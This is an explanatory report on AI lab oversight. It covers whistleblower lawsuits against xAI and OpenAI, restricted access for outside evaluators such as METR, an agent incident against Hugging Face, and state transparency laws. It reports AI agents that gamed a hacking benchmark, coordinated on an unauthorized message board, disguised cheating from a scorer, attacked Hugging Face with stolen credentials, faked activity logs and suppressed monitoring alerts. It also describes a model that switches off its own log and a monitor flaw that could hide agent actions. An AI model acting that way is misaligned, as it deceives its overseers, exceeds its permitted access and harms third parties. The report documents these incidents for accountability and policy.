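In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, and Kim moved to safety work full time. The next month he sent xAI's legal department a report on discrimination by the model, and Ba received a copy. On Friday, September 12, Kim briefed Elon Musk on the project. The following Monday, Ba dismissed him, shortly before a planned demonstration of the findings. According to Kim, Ba said the project was "not working out". Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, objected by phone during the meeting. Kim says Hendrycks later told him that Ba kept changing the reason.

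The lawsuit, in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, makes five claims against xAI and SpaceX:

- xAI broke section 1102.5(b) of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, by punishing Kim for reporting suspected violations.
- It broke section 98.6(a) of the same code, which forbids punishing employees for using rights the code gives them, including those under section 1102.5.
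- It dismissed him in violation of public policy, a claim that California's courts developed to cover dismissals that harm the public.
- It broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, the general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- It broke the promise of good faith that California law reads into every contract, partly because it wanted to stop his equity from vesting.

SB 53 isn't on the list because it took effect more than three months after the dismissal. The two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the case, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The press had reported no ruling by early December 2026, so Kim's use of the law against a lab remains untested.

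Such cases can take years. Satrajit Chatterjee, a former Google researcher, sued the company in the same court in May 2022, also under section 1102.5, alleging that it had punished him for whistleblowing. *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) shows that he still had no trial date nine months later.

Employers can also try to move a case into private arbitration. SpaceX tried this with eight engineers it dismissed in 2022 after they circulated an open letter criticizing Musk's sexual posts. An appeals court let them stay in open court in November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. A 2022 federal law lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid arbitration even if they agreed to it, and National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit* explains that this extends to retaliation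 claims connected with the harassment. An engineer dismissed over a model's safety would usually have no similar way to avoid arbitration.

### How a court tells retaliation from a genuine breach

An employee can raise a legitimate concern and also break a serious rule, and an employer can dislike the concern and still be right about the rule. Courts need a way to decide cases in which both are true. Under section 1102.5 a California court would go through roughly these steps:

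1. **Protected act.** The employee must have had reasonable cause to suspect a violation of law, and must have reported it to a recipient the section allows. The section also covers employees whom the employer fears may make such a report.
2. **Knowledge.** The people behind the dismissal must have known of the report, or believed that the employee had made or might make one. A manager can't retaliate for something they've never heard about.
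3. **Contribution.** As under SB 53, the report need only have contributed to the dismissal, and the employee must show that it probably did.
4. **The employer's answer.** The employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence, again as under SB 53, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This standard is well above "more likely than not", though below the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt".

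Timing is often the first evidence that a protected act contributed to a dismissal. Since 2024, section 98.6 has provided for a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the protected act. That is probably why Kim's lawyers added a section 98.6 claim to a nearly identical one under section 1102.5.

A *pretext* is a stated reason that hides the real one. Typical signs are that the employer changes its explanation, skips its usual procedure, revives an old offense, or doesn't punish others for the same thing. The California Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that employees suing under section 1102.5 don't have to prove pretext. An employee can win even when the employer's reason was genuine, if the employee's report contributed to the decision and the employer can't prove it would have made the same decision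 anyway.

Suppose the engineer who found the logging fault reports a legal violation to the state and also copies the lab's training code to a home computer. Two weeks later, the lab dismisses the engineer for the copying. If the lab has dismissed everyone else it caught copying code, it will probably win a retaliation case, even if an executive was furious about the report. If it only warned three other people for copying code, it will struggle to explain why the engineer deserved worse.

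### Applying the test to the public facts

The first step looks hardest for the three OpenAI researchers. They argued for an industry agreement on model design, and no law forbids looped models. They would have a better case if one of them had told a manager that OpenAI was violating SB 53 by ignoring its own safety framework, or that a particular model posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. What Balesni told the board member is not public. Sharing information with Greenblatt would not itself be protected, because neither law covers reports to outside researchers. The three wrote their open letter after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them.

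Aschenbrenner's memo warned of weak defenses against spies, which are dangerous but not necessarily illegal. Similarly, the safety executive objected to a launch, which can be unwise without breaking the law. The pending federal bill covers security lapses, so it would help someone in Aschenbrenner's position.

Kim has the clearest protected act, because he sent a written report to the legal department. His lawyers have had to read some of the laws he cites broadly, though. One, a federal ban on sharing information about making weapons, applies to people who know that the recipient intends a violent crime. Another, a California provision, says AI "should" not discriminate, which sounds more like a principle than a duty on private companies. Kim's view of the law only has to be reasonable, not correct, but xAI could still ask whether he had these laws in mind in 2025 or his lawyers found them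 later. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* describes section 1102.5 as also covering threats to public health or safety, which would help Kim. The section itself, however, refers only to breaches of laws and regulations.

The second step should be easy in most of these cases. Balesni posted the proposal where Pachocki could read it, Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board, and Kim complained to the man who dismissed him.

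The timing of the dismissals gives the employees some support, but it also fits other explanations. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers within about two months of Balesni's proposal and the safety executive within weeks of her objection. xAI dismissed Kim three days after his meeting with Musk. The Information's story appeared between the researchers' advocacy and their dismissal, however, and a company hunting for a leak would have acted at the same time whatever it thought of their views. Kim had been complaining for nine months before he lost his job, so xAI could argue that something else prompted the decision. In Aschenbrenner's case, unless OpenAI had only just discovered the document it objected to, the delay weakens the company's position more than his, because the document was six months old.

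The evidence about stated reasons is even less complete. OpenAI's general explanation for the October dismissals has stayed the same, but what the researchers say they heard in private doesn't quite match it. Korbak, for example, says the company cited his contact with METR, which its public statements haven't mentioned as a reason. A jury might see this as a sign of pretext, or might think OpenAI was avoiding detail in public. The researchers' case would be much stronger if it turned out that managers also use Signal for work and keep their jobs. If OpenAI has a message in which one of the researchers revealed the secret design, it could meet even the clear and convincing standard.

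The best evidence of pretext in Kim's case is Hendrycks's account of the changing reasons given for Kim's dismissal. But Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which named Kim its president a week before the lawsuit, so xAI's lawyers would certainly question his impartiality. Kim's claim about his equity also complicates the argument, because an employer that dismisses someone purely to save money on shares has acted badly but hasn't punished them for making a report.

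### What dismissals do to the staff who remain

The three researchers wrote that their sudden dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Two former OpenAI employees, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, also criticized the dismissals, and Mishkin warned staff at any lab that they could lose their jobs at any moment.

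These people are all critics of the company and most have lost their jobs there, so they are not ideal witnesses to the mood inside. The complaint also predates the dismissals. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of human-level AI, and blamed the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff. Current employees would know best, but Mowshowitz found that they had made no public comment on the October dismissals. They may be afraid, they may agree with the company, or lawyers may have advised them to say nothing.

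OpenAI can fairly cite some evidence that it does not ban criticism in general. Shortly before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Mowshowitz also credits the company with tolerating many candid posts by staff over the years. But employees who thought public criticism was safe may now worry more about talking privately with an evaluator, which OpenAI could treat as mishandling information.

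People inside the labs kept talking to journalists. The Axios report appeared less than eight weeks after the dismissals, although Mills doesn't say how many of its sources worked at OpenAI. The dismissals may have pushed people toward anonymity, which would leave outsiders with more accounts they can't check and fewer named people to question. Phone searches could have a similar effect, because staff who expect one will be more careful to leave no messages on their phones. At xAI, some people left instead of falling silent. Kim says most of its safety team quit after he lost his job, though he doesn't say why each of them left.

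The dismissed researchers had asked for clear rules on contact with outside organizations. OpenAI supplied some in November, when it let assessors from four organizations start work inside the company. Apollo Research may talk freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Those employees now have a clear procedure for sharing bad news about a model, but OpenAI will know about the conversation before they can discuss it in substance.

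## Outside evaluators and the limits of their access

OpenAI's rule about unplanned conversations is one of many contract terms that determine what third-party evaluators can learn when they examine a lab's models or practices. The best known of these outside organizations is METR, a nonprofit that has tested frontier models since 2023. Labs influence an examination before it begins because they choose the evaluator and negotiate the terms.

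### What an evaluator can examine

Suppose METR wanted to check the engineer's finding that a model switches off its own log in 3 percent of long tasks. With access only to the model, it could run 300 long tasks and would expect to see the fault about nine times. Evaluators don't need permission to do this with a model that anyone can use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several DeepSeek and Qwen models that it tested without their makers' involvement.

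A model may behave differently in a test than in real work, and an evaluator can see the real work only in the lab's logs. Internal documents could show whether the lab already knew about a fault and what it decided to do. Staff could point evaluators to logs and documents they wouldn't have thought to ask for.

Evaluators have usually had little time to test models. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The British government's testers received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch.

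METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but labs give it free access to their models and often have a say in what it publishes. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. Lawyers might need to check a post for trade secrets, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's image.

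### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), on July 8 an agent that couldn't legitimately solve its task set up an unauthorized message board. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted there and found a way to produce the right code for any task.

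The agents wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would fail them for cheating, so they spent days trying to disguise the cheating, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of events, and asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the models had behaved. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk, its chief scientist, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

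OpenAI invited the outside evaluators for two days, starting on July 29, and then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" during that time. The team did not understand the complex way the agents had organized themselves until the last day, so a report written after the first two days would have missed it.

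OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which their report calls "extremely long". If all three had worked 13 hours on each of the six days, they would have had about 11 minutes per transcript, so they had AI models do much of the reading. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong pointed out that, according to the full report, the analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI paid for, and ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol.

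That model had itself accounted for about 5 percent of the activity under investigation. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless description, and the AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that the analyst had understated this on purpose. Still, relying on an analyst closely related to the model under investigation would be much less safe if models ever did hide one another's misconduct.

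The investigators' agreement with OpenAI put several important matters out of reach:

- **Other dates.** They could study only July 7 to 13. OpenAI had already said that agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13.
- **OpenAI's conduct.** They could not assess its safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or the full extent of the breach.
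- **The main model.** They couldn't run the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the inquiry covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably revealed more about how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem.

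OpenAI had some defense. Its own report covered the whole two months, though in less depth, and restricting access to a model that has just broken into another company is a sensible precaution. But OpenAI could have let the investigators query the model under tight security. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called in July for inquiries into what drives such misbehavior and how training produced it. The second question is hard to answer without access to the model or its training history.

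The inquiry still gave the public information it probably would not have had otherwise. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents carried out the attack. In an opening note reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions except where they said so. OpenAI therefore limited the investigators' report mainly by restricting what they could ask.

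That summer OpenAI also tried the opposite arrangement, with wide access and little publication. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The two researchers saw code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

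OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose the redactions. OpenAI had good reason to keep the details private until it fixed the flaws, but hiding that it had removed something did not improve security. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified the patches.

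### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are acceptable, and METR has reviewed several of them. For a February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and assessed what Anthropic had cut from the public version. This is useful even when the reviewer has no complaints, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a redaction protects sensitive information or hides an unfavorable result.

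In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of another Anthropic report from February, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the survey's sample, questions and framing made it weak evidence of overall risk. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

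METR has since published its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In November, Boise State Public Radio reported that a recent account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development had made people in the field worry that the top companies were getting close to having AI build more powerful models on its own.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evidence about which techniques make research faster could also intensify the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But when an evaluator's conclusion rests on private evidence, readers have to take the evaluator's word for it. Showing the full evidence to a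 second evaluator would reduce this problem without revealing anything to rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic limit METR in different ways. OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators publish detailed evidence on a narrow question, while Anthropic lets METR examine broader questions but can require it to withhold some of the evidence. Anthropic's approach is more useful to readers who trust METR, and OpenAI's is more useful to readers who want to check METR's work.

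### What the labs promised and what they signed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that outside evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in negotiations as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one lab would carry secrets to another.

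Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports. By October 8 Anthropic's position had apparently softened, and a week later it announced its terms with METR.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. The company can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly challenge those without revealing what they cover. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators.

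OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, on narrower terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment staff see them | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns through rewards | One run only, with a second assessment still under negotiation |
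| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months, with OpenAI choosing which staff it can freely talk to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

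Altman pledged employee-like access, but none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Zvi adds that none of the assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, pointed out in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed safety researchers, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had asked colleagues why the company was still haggling over access that Altman had publicly promised.

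OpenAI replies that nobody has set standards for this kind of assessment, that this is a first phase, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its assessors can see unreleased models and training records, and METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. This is an improvement over a week of testing before a launch, but it falls short of what Altman promised.

Anthropic's terms are also less generous than its headline suggests. Only METR has employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August report, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish.

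The exclusion of model architecture could matter a great deal, because researchers feared that Astra's looped layers might weaken monitoring. If Anthropic adopted a similar design, METR could measure how much the model wrote down but couldn't examine the design itself. OpenAI might be more open on this point, because its general list of what assessors may receive includes source code.

### What staff will tell an evaluator

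Evaluators who work inside a lab still depend on employees to speak frankly. During OpenAI's monitoring pilot, someone from the company accompanied the evaluators on site. Reuters reported that negotiators later discussed having lab employees observe embedded evaluators as they worked. An observer might catch an evaluator copying secrets, but would also hear which employees complained. OpenAI employees have another reason for caution because the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact there, in disputed circumstances.

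METR proposed that evaluators be able to interview staff privately. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo instead bars Apollo from publishing anything it learns from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose the engineer tells Apollo about the logging fault. Apollo could look for it in the records it already has and publish what it finds without mentioning the conversation. This protects the engineer, and also the company, which can fairly object to a report full of rumors. But if Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the fault, the request could identify the engineer, just as an anonymous hotline report could. If OpenAI refused, the published report would still have a visible gap, though readers wouldn't know whether the fault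 was dangerous or trivial.

Access to written messages also has a drawback. If staff expect an evaluator to read everything on Slack, some will stop putting doubts in writing, and the lab's own managers may hear fewer of them. Evaluators can reduce this effect by publishing conclusions about the company without quoting or identifying individual employees. Private interviews also help, because they let staff raise doubts without leaving a record that their manager can search.

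### The White House accord and California's bills

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems;
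2. an internal team that checks that those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. The signatories accepted that it might one day "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

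CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed to a timetable for following through. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance.

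Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. OpenAI has already described its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic has mentioned the accord in connection with METR. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have announced no comparable arrangements, so they may have more to do to meet the deadline, though Google DeepMind and Meta have worked with METR on a trial of its risk assessments.

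The accord also has no provision on publication. An auditor who reports only to the board can still do some good, because directors can overrule a chief executive. But the accord promises to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended, and a private audit can do little to provide that.

California legislators are considering who counts as a competent auditor. In September OpenAI announced support for two of their bills, SB 813, on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Rules like these can address the gap the accord left. If the state defined what auditors must know and which conflicts of interest disqualify them, a lab would find it harder to hire a friendly consultant and call the result an audit.

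Standards for auditors do not by themselves give an auditor the right to enter a lab, though. Listed companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, and this mostly works because the law requires audited accounts and regulates the auditors. A state that certified AI evaluators but let labs decline evaluations would lack the equivalent of the requirement for audited accounts.

### Can an evaluator criticize a lab it depends on?

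One reader of the Hugging Face report argued on LessWrong that nobody should call it independent, because if OpenAI disliked what the investigators wrote, it could refuse access next time, stop supplying free computing or invite someone more agreeable. The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that AI companies could give outsiders access, since outsiders already get it to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

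METR's record with Anthropic is the best evidence against the strong version of this argument. METR said publicly in May that one of Anthropic's reports didn't support its conclusion, yet in October Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. In November OpenAI also invited METR back, after a report that detailed the limits OpenAI had imposed.

But this record comes from the companies that gave METR access. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety and gains something from publishing criticism of itself. A lab that feared the result could have declined, and the public would have had no report to compare. METR is also unusual in taking no payment. A firm that relied on labs' fees would have more to lose from a harsh report, and the accord lets each company choose whom to hire.

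METR's dependence on labs for access has affected what it investigates more visibly than what it reports. Nothing suggests that it softened what it wrote about the week of July 7, but it accepted an assignment that left out the other weeks. Its only real bargaining power was to refuse, which would have meant no outside report at all. Taking the job and listing everything out of scope was probably the better choice, since a regulator with legal powers can at least use the list to see where to look.

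Labs also depend on evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly promised independent scrutiny, so they would look bad if METR quit and explained why. This gives METR some leverage as long as few other organizations have its expertise and reputation. That leverage will shrink as more firms start doing evaluations, unless the new firms insist on similar terms.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary for companies.

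## Transparency laws, state investigations and lawsuits

California's SB 53 has required labs to make certain reports since January 2026. The European Union has similar rules, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. But SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force, did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and California relied on much older laws when it sued OpenAI over the attack.

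### What labs must publish and report

| Law | In force | Public documents | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
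| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 | Similar to California's, from 2028 | Set by the act for the same kinds of incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Mainly a summary of training data | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

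SB 53 asks the most of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) gives these companies four main duties:

1. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally, and then follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.
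2. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
3. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
4. They must report critical safety incidents to the same office.

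A lab also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

An analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A lab could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The public also never sees the last two kinds of report, which the act exempts from California's public records law. From 2027, the emergency office must give legislators and the governor an annual summary of incidents without company names.

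Late changes weakened the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed the definitions of some incidents to require actual harm, and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public reports.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act may become stricter after it takes effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will evaluate large developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can write rules and that the act explicitly lets it consider further reporting requirements. Labs will also have to file disclosure statements every two years and help pay for the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety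 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In California, by contrast, legislators would have to amend the statute to add most new duties.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits (Latham & Watkins, 2026). New York's legislators removed a similar requirement from their bill. The Illinois audits and the duty to have a safety framework don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

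The EU requires labs to disclose more, but most of it goes to officials. Makers of the most capable models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still obey the AI Act. The maximum fine for a company with $30 billion in turnover would be $900 million.

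Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a lab under these laws or formally accused one of breaking them. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied and said its safety report on the model had merely clarified ambiguous wording in the framework. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute shows that the duty to follow a framework could be hard to enforce, because the lab writes the framework and can later say what it meant.

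Companies may also sue to block disclosure laws, as xAI did in December 2025 over a different California law, which makes AI companies reveal information about their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 would be harder to attack on this ground, since it lets labs redact their trade secrets.

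### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so the 2027 laws wouldn't clearly cover a repeat of the attack either.

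The definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. Nobody reported one here. The fourth covers a model that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside a test designed to bring out that behavior.
- The episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

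Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's agents might have met the first two conditions, but that the third would be the hardest to meet because the attack did limited financial damage and injured no one. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower, covering tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, while OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

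After Snow spoke, the evidence of deception became stronger when the investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported later in August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The emergency office still defended its position, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The engineer's logging fault would raise the same difficulty. A model that switches off its own log is getting around monitoring, perhaps deceptively, but it is unclear whether a rate of 3 percent demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The lab makes the first judgment, and it has little reason to decide that it does. In a similar case, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press. That case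 seems to fit the fourth category better than the July attack does, because the agents weren't in a hacking test. OpenAI may have reported it to the state, but the public would have no way of knowing.

Even a compulsory report could be very short, because the law requires only the date, a brief description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need more information to tell whether an incident shows deception or greater risk, and the report is supposed to provide that information. They propose that labs report unexpected behavior and security failures before anyone gets hurt, and that agencies have the power to investigate further. To keep this manageable, they suggest longer deadlines for events that don't need an immediate response.

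Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed the stronger SB 1047, have since called for strengthening SB 53.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

An attorney general can investigate a company without a reporting law. In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that doesn't require a lawsuit. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into security incidents at the company. OpenAI said it looked forward to working with Bonta's office.

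About seven weeks later, on November 16, Bonta sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times but, according to the state, refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

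OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give many briefings without handing over the documents behind them. But the state wanted a list of incidents that OpenAI had evidently already counted, which shouldn't take seven weeks, even if that is not long to collect and check the records of so many incidents.

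The suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, and makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In fact, he alleges, it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems, and it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies.
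- **Public nuisance.** California law uses this term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

It also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

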